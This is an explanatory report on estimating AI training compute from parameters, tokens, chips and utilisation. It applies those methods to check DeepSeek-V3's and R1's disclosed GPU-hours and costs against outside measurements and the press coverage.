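# Reported training compute and cluster sizes of Chinese frontier AI models

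## How training compute is measured and estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write the totals in shorthand, so 3e24 FLOP means 3 followed by 24 zeros. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and cost more to train, and the European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for models trained with more than a certain amount.

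Chinese companies that build frontier models, meaning models close to the best in the world, vary widely in how much they disclose about their compute. DeepSeek gave the number of chips used to train its V3 model and the hours they ran. Moonshot AI gave neither for its Kimi K3, nor the amount of training data. These gaps matter because the United States restricts which AI chips Nvidia, the leading maker, may sell to China, and the debate over those restrictions is partly about what Chinese companies have managed to train and on how many chips. Some of the available numbers are disclosed figures from the developer, while others are estimates that outsiders worked out from other facts. Most estimates are calculated either from the model and its training data or from the chips and their running time.

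### Counting operations from the model

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers measure training text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, chips run the text through the model to get a prediction for each token (the forward pass), then work back from the error to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass).

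In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much. At each layer of the model the chips must work out how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that they can carry the correction further back. Two operations forward and four back make six:

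Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule specifies "active" parameters because in a mixture-of-experts model each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, lists 671 billion total parameters for that model and 37 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate the compute eighteenfold. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, writes the rule with total parameters, which is right only for the dense models it has in mind, where every token uses every parameter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, states that only active parameters count.

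If a developer trains a model on the same text several times, each pass adds to the token count. One of the Commission's example models was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the number to enter is 10 trillion.

The rule omits some computation, including part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8e25 FLOP by the simple rule with 4.06e25 by a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. For DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues give about 250 billion operations per token on texts of 4,096 tokens. The rule gives six times 37 billion, or 222 billion, which is 11% lower. In the pretraining that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, attention was only about 2% of the computation. These corrections are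 small compared with the other uncertainties, though Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious omission. After pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing text, the model writes answers to problems, and developers score them and adjust the parameters towards the answers that scored well. A published count of pretraining tokens excludes the tokens in these answers, and training on one of them takes more compute than training on a pretraining token. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes the usual six. Some methods also run a forward pass through a frozen copy of the model for comparison, which adds two more. The total is eight to ten operations per active parameter for each token used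 in training, plus two for each token in a discarded answer. A developer's own logs can also omit some of this compute. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that verl, a software package for reinforcement learning, reports utilisation only for the step that updates the parameters, and not for writing answers or running the comparison copy.

The rule also assumes a single run with no restarts. If a run goes wrong and the developer restarts from an earlier state, or trains three versions and releases one, the chips do extra work that the released model's token count does not reflect. Definitions differ on whether to count this work. The European Commission excludes failed experiments but includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model), unless that data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and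 colleagues would prefer to exclude synthetic data because developers can reuse it across models, but they concede that the AI Act lists it among the things to include.

### Working from chips and hours

The other calculation needs no knowledge of the model at all:

Training compute = chips × seconds of running time × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Developers who disclose anything about hardware often give a total in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip, usually called a GPU (graphics processing unit), running for one hour. A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second in the maker's specification. Utilisation, also called model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the share of that peak that goes into useful training work.

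People make mistakes with the peak rate in the formula, which depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. A chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but less precisely. The Commission counts an operation the same in either format, so switching to 8-bit shortens a training run without changing its compute. Chipmakers also often advertise the rate for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a fixed pattern. The rate for ordinary, dense arithmetic is half the advertised one.

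The peak rate also depends on the version of the chip. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. Both come as an SXM module, which sits on a shared board inside a server, and as a slower plug-in PCIe card. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, which needs a US licence for export to China. Dense peak rates, in trillions of operations per second, are as follows.

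| Chip and version | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| H800 SXM | 989 | 1,979 |
| H800 PCIe | about 756 | 1,513 |
| B200 SXM | 2,250 | 4,500 |

The H800 SXM figures come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a report by engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group, and they match half the sparse rates that Nvidia lists for the H100 SXM. The PCIe figures are half the sparse rates in Lenovo's product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*. Nvidia lists sparse rates for a board of eight B200 chips, so the dense rate for one chip is the listed rate divided by sixteen.

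The figure of 1,513 trillion operations per second is easy to misapply because it is both the H800 PCIe card's sparse 16-bit rate and its dense 8-bit rate, and some estimates use it for H800s in general. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses it for 8-bit training. But DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM*, a code library for 8-bit arithmetic, has reached 1,550 trillion operations per second on an H800, which is above the PCIe card's theoretical maximum. The correct figure for SXM chips is 1,979, and an analyst who enters 1,513 with the same utilisation will overstate the GPU-hours, and therefore the cost, by about 31%. In Denain and Wu's sample, this affects only MiniMax-M2.

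No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some steps cannot begin until others end. To save memory, a developer may also have the chips discard intermediate results and compute them again, and the standard measure of utilisation does not count this repeated work. *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models run by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 30–50% utilisation as typical of large runs. Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

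Denain and Wu, who also write for Epoch AI, assume a lower utilisation of 15–35% for H800s because the chip has slower memory and slower links than the H100. The PCIe card does have slower memory, but the SXM module has the same memory bandwidth as the H100, according to the table by Zhang and colleagues. On their own H800s, DeepSeek's engineers measured 39% when counting only the half of the attention arithmetic that the model needs and 44% when counting all of it, both above Denain and Wu's range. Both figures are relative to the 16-bit peak, although V3 did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit; relative to the 8-bit peak, they would be about half as large. Newer chips do not always reach higher utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records 21% on Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, or 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. For a pretraining run on Hopper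 chips whose developer published no utilisation, 30% of the 16-bit peak is a fair guess, though 20% or 45% would not be surprising.

Reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently. *CTRL* (2026) explains that a model writes its answers one token at a time, so the chip spends more time fetching numbers from memory than computing, and its workload shrinks as the shorter answers finish. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that writing answers takes 70–80% of the time in typical reinforcement learning training tasks. In one recorded run, GPUs spent about half their time waiting for the slowest worker to finish. Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning at 5–20% in the body of their article and at 1–10% in its appendix. They do not explain the difference, and an estimate that relies on either range is rough.

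### A worked example

Take an invented model with 30 billion active parameters, which its developer trains on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 30e9 × 15e12 = 2.7e24 FLOP. An H800 SXM running in 16-bit at 30% utilisation performs 989e12 × 0.30 × 3,600 useful operations in an hour, about 1.07e18, so the run needs some 2.5 million GPU-hours. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the bill lies between $3.8 million and $7.6 million. Different utilisation changes everything except the compute:

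| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Weeks on 2,000 chips | Weeks on 10,000 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.1 million | 15 | 3 | $7.6–15.2 million |
| 30% | 2.5 million | 7.5 | 1.5 | $3.8–7.6 million |
| 50% | 1.5 million | 4.5 | 0.9 | $2.3–4.6 million |

An outsider who knew only the hardware would estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. Suppose the developer announced that 2,000 H800s ran for seven and a half weeks, or about 4.5 million seconds. With a guess of 30% utilisation, the hardware formula gives 2,000 × 4.5e6 × 989e12 × 0.30, again about 2.7e24 FLOP. But if the true utilisation was 40%, the run used 3.6e24. This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the data for both methods. Erben and colleagues report that when analysts have applied both methods to the same model, the estimates usually agree, and differ by a factor of two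 at most.

GPU-hours on different chips are not comparable. At the same 30% utilisation, the example run would take 1.1 million GPU-hours on B200s instead of 2.5 million on H800s. GPU-hours also don't translate directly into compute when part of the work is reinforcement learning. If the same developer used another 2.7e23 FLOP, a tenth of the original compute, for reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, it would take another 1.5 million GPU-hours on H800s, so 10% more compute would add 60% more GPU-hours.

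Cluster size alone is a poor guide to training compute. A cluster of 2,000 H800s running for four months at 30% utilisation performs about 6.2e24 FLOP, while one of 10,000 running for two weeks at the same utilisation performs 3.6e24. A small cluster does limit compute, however, because developers rarely wait very long for a run to finish. Leading runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. In that time, 2,000 H800s at 30% utilisation can perform between 3e24 and 6e24 FLOP, so a developer that reports using such a cluster for a 5e25 FLOP run would need to explain the discrepancy.

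### The final run, research compute and the fleet

These calculations cover only the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce the released model. Research compute also includes smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data generation, failed attempts and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final runs. For two Chinese companies whose accounts they studied, the shares were 12% and 23%. If those proportions held for the invented developer, a final run costing $5 million would imply total research compute spending of roughly $22 million to $52 million. The final run's share of computation is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-tuned final run does.

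The fleet is every chip a company owns or rents, including those used to answer customers' questions. It limits what the company could train, but a developer may use only a small part of it to train any one model. A fleet of 50,000 H800s could finish the example run in a little over two days. So a report that a company has 50,000 chips does not contradict its statement that it trained a model on 2,000, and a cheap final run does not show that the company's operating costs are low. Much of the public dispute about Chinese compute involves comparing one company's final run with another's research budget or fleet.

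### What outsiders can check

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained values of the parameters, so anyone can count the total parameters and work out the active ones from the model's design and the number of sub-networks that each token uses. If the developer names the chip and its version, anyone can also look up the chip's peak rate. The weights do not show how many tokens the model was trained on, how many chips trained it or how long they ran. The public has to rely on the developer for those figures unless someone with access to the records discloses them. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out chips could confirm rough hardware figures without seeing anything secret about the model, but those companies would have to cooperate.

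When a developer discloses nothing useful, analysts can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute they know. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much guesswork they involve. The best-supported estimates have an error range of a factor of three in either direction, the middle grade a factor of ten, and the most speculative a factor of about 31. A 50% difference between two models' estimates therefore does not show that one used more compute.

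When a developer publishes both tokens and GPU-hours, outsiders can also check whether the two figures imply a plausible utilisation. If the hypothetical developer had claimed to train its model in 1 million GPU-hours on H800 SXMs, the implied utilisation would be 76% of the 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range. Training in 8-bit would explain this, since the same throughput is only 38% of the 8-bit peak. Otherwise, the reported hours are too low or the tokens too high. The check catches careless figures and those misstated by different factors, but it misses cases where a developer understates tokens and hours by the same factor.

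## DeepSeek-V3 and the claim of 2,048 H800 chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024 with a technical report that describes the training hardware in unusual detail. DeepSeek reported training the model on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months, at a cost of $5.576 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, and a public argument began over whether the company had understated its costs. Because DeepSeek published the number of training tokens and GPU-hours, outsiders can check whether its figures are consistent and compare them with what other engineers achieve on similar chips.

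### What DeepSeek disclosed

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's statement that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on "our own cluster with 2048 H800 GPUs". The cluster had 256 servers with eight chips each, according to The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*.

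After pretraining, DeepSeek ran two much shorter stages. In context extension, it trained the model on longer texts so that the model could handle long documents. In post-training, it used worked examples and reinforcement learning to make the model follow instructions and answer well. The running times below assume that every stage used the whole cluster.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 chips |
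|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 54 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 57 days |

Anyone can confirm the parameter counts from the published model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* does this for the experts, sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. The model has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert consists of three 2,048-by-7,168 tables of numbers, for a total of about 654 billion parameters. The other 17 billion parameters process every token. Each of these layers uses 8 of its 256 experts for a given token, so about 20 billion of the 654 billion are active. Adding the 17 billion gives the 37 billion that DeepSeek reports.

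### What the $5.576 million covers

The dollar figure is the total GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek owned the cluster, so it did not pay this rent, and The Next Platform did not know whether $2 was the usual price in China. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 1.376 million H100 GPU-hours and a cost of $2.75 million for the open model Olmo 3.1, which also works out at $2 an hour. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, V3's final run would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

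Buying such a cluster costs far more than renting it for two months. Zhao and colleagues, the DeepSeek engineers who described V3's hardware in 2025, estimate that the network alone costs $4,390 per connected chip, or about $9 million for 2,048 chips, excluding the GPUs themselves.

DeepSeek stated in the technical report that the $5.576 million covers only "the official training of DeepSeek-V3". It excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which change or remove one part of a design to measure its effect. Some of this work was large, including tests of 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, as Zhao and colleagues describe. The figure also excludes salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German news article, describes the sum as probably a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu found that final runs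 used 12% and 23% of research compute at two other Chinese companies. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its total research compute would have cost between $24 million and $46 million.

### Checking the arithmetic

Pretraining compute is estimated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which for DeepSeek-V3 is 6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12, or about 3.3e24 FLOP. The reported 2.664 million GPU-hours equal 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, which implies about 3.4e14 useful operations per second on each chip.

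Zhao and colleagues confirm that DeepSeek uses the SXM version of the H800. V3's chips therefore averaged 35% of that version's 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. V3 used both formats, so its maximum speed lay between the two peaks. Epoch AI put utilisation at 23% of the 8-bit peak because it assumed DeepSeek had the slower PCIe cards.

An average of 35% is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for H800s, but ordinary for large runs in general. Epoch AI considered DeepSeek's hours "if anything high" for a model of this design and was puzzled that the run had cost so much. It found no evidence that the company had underreported.

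The figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours depends heavily on the mixture-of-experts design. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 6e25 FLOP to train on the same text. To finish in the same number of GPU-hours, each chip would have had to run at three times its 8-bit peak, which is impossible.

Suppose that someone accepts the 14.8 trillion tokens and the 54 days but doubts the number of chips. The number then depends only on utilisation, here as a share of the 16-bit peak:

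| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Chips needed for 54 days | Rental cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 million | about 3,500 | $9.2 million |
| 35% | 2.6 million | about 2,000 | $5.3 million |
| 50% | 1.8 million | about 1,400 | $3.7 million |

Even if the chips averaged only 20% of their peak throughput, which would be a poor result for a team this skilled, the pretraining run would have cost less than $10 million. If DeepSeek had secretly used 10,000 H800s for the same 54 days and the same text, the chips would have averaged 7% of their peak, which a company would be unlikely to accept in a run it had spent months preparing.

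The arithmetic is a much weaker test of the cluster size than of the GPU-hours. Ten thousand H800s at 35% utilisation would have finished the pretraining in 11 days, with the same GPU-hours and rental cost. Only DeepSeek's statement that training on a trillion tokens took 3.7 days implies a cluster of 2,048 chips.

In a later paper from the company, Zhao and colleagues timed V3's training on 2,048 chips while comparing two ways of wiring the network. Each training step, which ends with an update to the parameters, took 19.926 seconds, and the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that built a benchmark on V3, notes that DeepSeek's batches grew to 15,360 texts per step. At 4,096 tokens per text, that is 62.9 million tokens every 19.926 seconds, or 272.8 billion a day, matching the reported rate. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days.

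According to the same paper, DeepSeek had designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but deployed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Both figures are for this one network. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* puts DeepSeek's whole fleet at around 50,000 Hopper GPUs.

Some of the figures agree automatically because they are not independent. The pretraining total is exactly 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek seems to have calculated it from the training speed instead of adding up logged hours. The step time, batch size and daily tokens also come from DeepSeek. Inventing these numbers would have been harder because they had to be consistent across two papers, but that consistency is weaker evidence than an outsider's inspection of the records would be.

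The token count and GPU hours therefore still rest on DeepSeek's word, because every ratio above would be the same if the company had halved both. DeepSeek also had a reason to prefer small numbers, since Interconnects argues that using little compute is part of how the company presents its work. However, an analysis of the published weights suggests that V3 was trained on Hopper chips, and 14.8 trillion tokens is a normal amount of text for a model of that period. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, was trained on about 15 trillion.

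### How DeepSeek kept the chips busy

Reaching 35% on H800s took a lot of work, mainly because a mixture-of-experts model moves so much data between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers. The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. In each of the 58 layers with experts, this list has to travel to the chips that hold the token's eight experts, and the results have to travel back.

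Chips in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia cut the H800's total NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, or 200 in each direction. Servers exchange data over InfiniBand, a type of network for large computers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. Zhao and colleagues assume practical speeds of about 160 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 40 over InfiniBand.

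Epoch AI estimated how long communication between chips would take if DeepSeek had not optimized it. Sending each token's vector to eight experts in each of 58 layers, in 16-bit numbers, moves about 1e20 bytes over the whole run. At 50 gigabytes per second per chip, that takes 11 days. The results must also be sent back, and the backward pass repeats both transfers, so the total time is about four times as long. At the practical speed of 40 gigabytes per second, communication alone would take 56 days, slightly longer than the entire pretraining run.

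DeepSeek cut this traffic partly through the model's design. It divided each layer's experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on one server, and restricted every token to experts on at most four servers. If a token needs three experts on the same server, its list crosses the slow network once, and NVLink then distributes copies inside the server. The four-server limit therefore reduces the maximum number of crossings per token from eight to four. DeepSeek also sent the outgoing lists in 8-bit numbers, which halved their size, and kept the returning results in 16-bit for accuracy. Applying these changes to Epoch AI's calculation reduces the 56 days to about 21, assuming the backward pass moves as much data as the forward pass.

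DeepSeek overlapped most of the remaining transfer time with computation. It split each batch of text into smaller pieces, so that a chip could work on one piece while data for another was in transit. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, coordinates this across a pipeline, in which different groups of chips hold different layers of the model and each group passes its results to the next. Some chips are idle while the pipeline fills and empties. DeepSeek measured this idle time at about 2 of the 19.9 seconds in each step, or 10%.

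The overlap uses part of the H800's processing capacity, because the chip must manage the transfers itself. During training, DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of each chip's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do the arithmetic, for communication. It also trained the model without tensor parallelism, a common technique in which several chips share a single multiplication and constantly exchange partial results. Those exchanges would have been slow over the H800's reduced NVLink.

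The third part of the work was 8-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit number can represent only a narrow range of values, so rounding errors can spoil the training. To keep the numbers within range, DeepSeek gave a separate scaling factor to each strip of 128 intermediate values and each 128-by-128 block of parameters. In trials on smaller models, accuracy stayed within 0.25% of 16-bit training.

8-bit arithmetic speeds up training by much less than the theoretical factor of two. Zhao and colleagues complain that Hopper chips discard digits when they add up 8-bit products, and that applying the scaling factors requires moving data back and forth. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a paper on Nvidia's training software, Nvidia engineers Yan, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured the gain for V3 on GB200s, a Blackwell chip. Each chip processed 3,298 tokens per second in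 16-bit and 4,020 in 8-bit, a 22% gain. If the gain on H800s was similar, V3's 35% corresponds to about 28% in pure 16-bit training.

The smaller format also saves memory. According to Yan and colleagues, training V3 without any memory-saving methods would take 199.5 gigabytes per chip, while an H100 has 80. On H100s, they could overlap communication with computation only because 8-bit training had freed enough memory for the extra data in transit. DeepSeek's H800s have the same amount of memory, so its overlap probably also depended on 8-bit training.

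### What other engineers have measured

No one outside DeepSeek appears to have repeated the full run, which would cost millions of dollars and require training data that the company has not released. DeepSeek did publish important parts of its software, including DeepGEMM and DeepEP, a library that sends tokens to their experts.

In the closest outside test, Yan and colleagues at Nvidia trained V3's design on 1,024 H100s with 8-bit arithmetic and DeepEP, and each chip processed 1,412 tokens per second. DeepSeek's reported hours imply 1,543 tokens per second on each H800. At the H100 rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, 9% more than DeepSeek reported, and pretraining would cost $5.8 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

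Nvidia's test used H100s, which have the same peak rate as the H800 but more than twice the NVLink bandwidth, and this should have helped Nvidia. Its engineers also forced the software to spread tokens evenly over the experts, whereas in real training some experts receive more tokens than others and the remaining chips have to wait for them. But Nvidia used batches about half as large as DeepSeek's biggest, and smaller batches leave a pipeline idle for a larger share of the time. Nvidia's software was also general-purpose, and its engineers expected further improvements. It is plausible that DeepSeek was slightly faster with software it had written for one model on one cluster. The test is good evidence that 2.664 million GPU-hours is enough for 14.8 trillion tokens.

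Without this kind of engineering, the result would have been much worse. Yan and colleagues found that with the standard method of sending tokens to experts, communication between servers would have taken nearly half of each step on H100s. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes similar work at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance's system reached 32% utilisation on a mixture-of-experts model with 352 billion parameters, falling to 28% as the number of chips increased. It was about 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's training library, Megatron-LM, so Megatron-LM must have reached less than about 20%. An analyst who assumed DeepSeek had only standard software would have expected it to need roughly 3,500 chips.

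V3's 35% utilisation is higher than that of two open models whose developers publish both token counts and GPU-hours. According to figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Apertus-70B took about 6 million GPU-hours on H200s, which have the same peak rate as H100s. That implies 29% utilisation. The implied figure for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1, trained on 6.1 trillion tokens, is 24%, or somewhat more if the hours include later stages of training. Both are dense models, which are easier to train efficiently, but V3's use of 8-bit arithmetic could account for much of the difference.

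MLCommons has since added V3's pretraining to MLPerf Training, its set of speed tests for AI hardware, and published reference code. The test sends each token to at most four servers, as DeepSeek did, and requires batches at least as large as DeepSeek's largest. But it starts from trained weights, uses a different dataset and covers only a small slice of a full run. Its results can show how fast a given cluster processes tokens with V3's design, and Nvidia's measurement already supports that part of DeepSeek's account.

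### Comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

V3's GPU-hours attracted attention partly because Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B only five months earlier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained that model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 H100s. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would cost $62 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. The H100 and H800 have the same peak rates, so the two models' GPU-hours are directly comparable.

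| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (simple rule) | 3.3e24 FLOP | 3.8e25 FLOP | 11.5 |
| Total GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |

The difference in active parameters alone accounts for almost the whole gap. Llama is a dense model, so Meta needed about eleven times as many operations per token as DeepSeek. With attention included, Zhao and colleagues give 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama, 9.8 times as many as for V3. Combined with the difference in tokens, this explains a factor of 10.3. The remaining 7% would mean that DeepSeek did slightly more computation per GPU-hour.

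Meta could also have used a mixture of experts, but its researchers write that they chose a dense model to make training as stable as possible. Dense models are also easier to run efficiently. Yan and colleagues found that matrix multiplications, which make up most of the useful work, take about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B and less than 50% for V3. DeepSeek's engineering made up for V3's disadvantage. If V3 had run at half the speed, Llama would have used only five or six times as many GPU-hours.

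Meta's figures also raise a small doubt about DeepSeek's. Meta measured utilisation of 38–43% while Llama was training, but its total GPU-hours imply only 35%. Interruptions probably explain part of the difference, since Meta recorded 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in GPU memory. DeepSeek's pretraining total is the number of GPU-hours needed to process all the tokens at normal running speed, with no allowance for lost time. DeepSeek wrote that it never had to roll V3 back to an earlier state because training had gone wrong, but hardware can fail even when training is going well. A cluster of 2,048 chips has fewer failures than one of 16,384, and DeepSeek may have counted only productive hours. If it lost 5% of the time, the true total would be higher by about 140,000 GPU-hours, or $280,000.

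It is harder to explain how V3 could compete with Llama when it was trained with a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that even Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute as V3, does much worse on benchmarks. It attributes the difference to progress in model design, and suspects that DeepSeek may also have had better training data. Anyone can download V3 and test its quality, but DeepSeek has not published the training data.

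## DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over how many chips DeepSeek has

DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, so R1's cost comes on top of V3's. The company released R1 in January 2025 but did not publish that extra cost until September. In the meantime, journalists applied V3's figures to R1, while analysts and politicians gave much higher figures for how many chips DeepSeek owned.

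### What R1 added to V3

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, describes how the company made one. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training, and first used reinforcement learning alone to make an experimental model, R1-Zero. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then made R1 from the same base, alternating reinforcement learning with training on worked examples.

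The paper leaves the cost to its supplementary material, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the same paper, includes:

| Stage | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s, about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Writing the worked examples | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s, about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

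The chip counts and hours multiply out correctly, to 101,376 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 40,960 for R1. The full total of 147,000 GPU-hours is 5.3% of V3's 2.788 million, and V3's cluster of 2,048 chips could have done the work in three days. More than two-thirds of the total went into R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released as a separate model. Adding the total to V3's pretraining and context extension gives 2.93 million GPU-hours, or $5.86 million, from the start of pretraining to the finished R1.

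Like V3's figure, this one leaves out earlier research. DeepSeek first tried its method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using A100s, the Nvidia generation before Hopper, and the table has no line for those trials. It also has no line for the reward models that scored answers to general questions, or for the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. SemiAnalysis suspects that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. If so, that data was generated on OpenAI's chips, and the compute used would not appear in DeepSeek's GPU-hours.

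### Why the usual rule fits R1 badly

The rule for pretraining, six operations per active parameter per token, needs a token count, and in reinforcement learning the model writes the tokens itself. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each question. A program scores each answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards it or away from it, depends on the rest of the group:

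Advantage = (answer's score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns almost nothing from the group, although generating the answers still takes the full amount of compute.

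*DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail to estimate a range for R1-Zero's training compute. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. The average length rose during training from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Because GRPO compares the model with a frozen copy, each token takes the full ten operations per active parameter. The table below estimates the compute for several possible average lengths and compares each estimate with the most that 512 H800s could perform in 198 hours at their peak 16-bit speed.

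| Average answer | Tokens written | Compute | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 7.9e21 FLOP | 2% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43 billion | 1.6e22 FLOP | 4% |
| 16,000 tokens | 85 billion | 3.2e22 FLOP | 9% |
| Always the maximum | 211 billion | 7.8e22 FLOP | 22% |

These figures exclude attention, which adds substantial compute for answers this long. The disclosed hours still look plausible, since Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning between 1% and 20%. The figures also show that compute can be a poor guide to chip time. With answers averaging 8,000 tokens, R1-Zero would have used about 0.5% as much compute as V3's pretraining but 3.8% as many chip-hours. The six-operation rule would give an even lower compute figure, 9.5e21 FLOP, and converting that to hours at V3's 35% utilisation would give about 7,600 instead of the disclosed 101,000.

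The 5,000 hours for writing worked examples look small, because SemiAnalysis had expected this step to take a lot of compute. DeepSeek's finished dataset had about 800,000 examples, so each took an average of 22 seconds of one chip's time. At 5% utilisation, that is enough to write about 15,000 tokens per example, including discarded attempts, which is modest but not impossible.

### How V3's figures became R1's

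None of this was public when R1 caused a sharp fall in American technology shares in late January 2025. In the Fortune article *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, McKenna (2025) wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, but both figures are for V3. TechSpot's *DeepSeek's AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* likewise described R1 as trained on 2,048 H800s for $5.576 million. It contrasted this with "true costs" of $1.6 billion, an estimate of what the company had spent on servers over its history.

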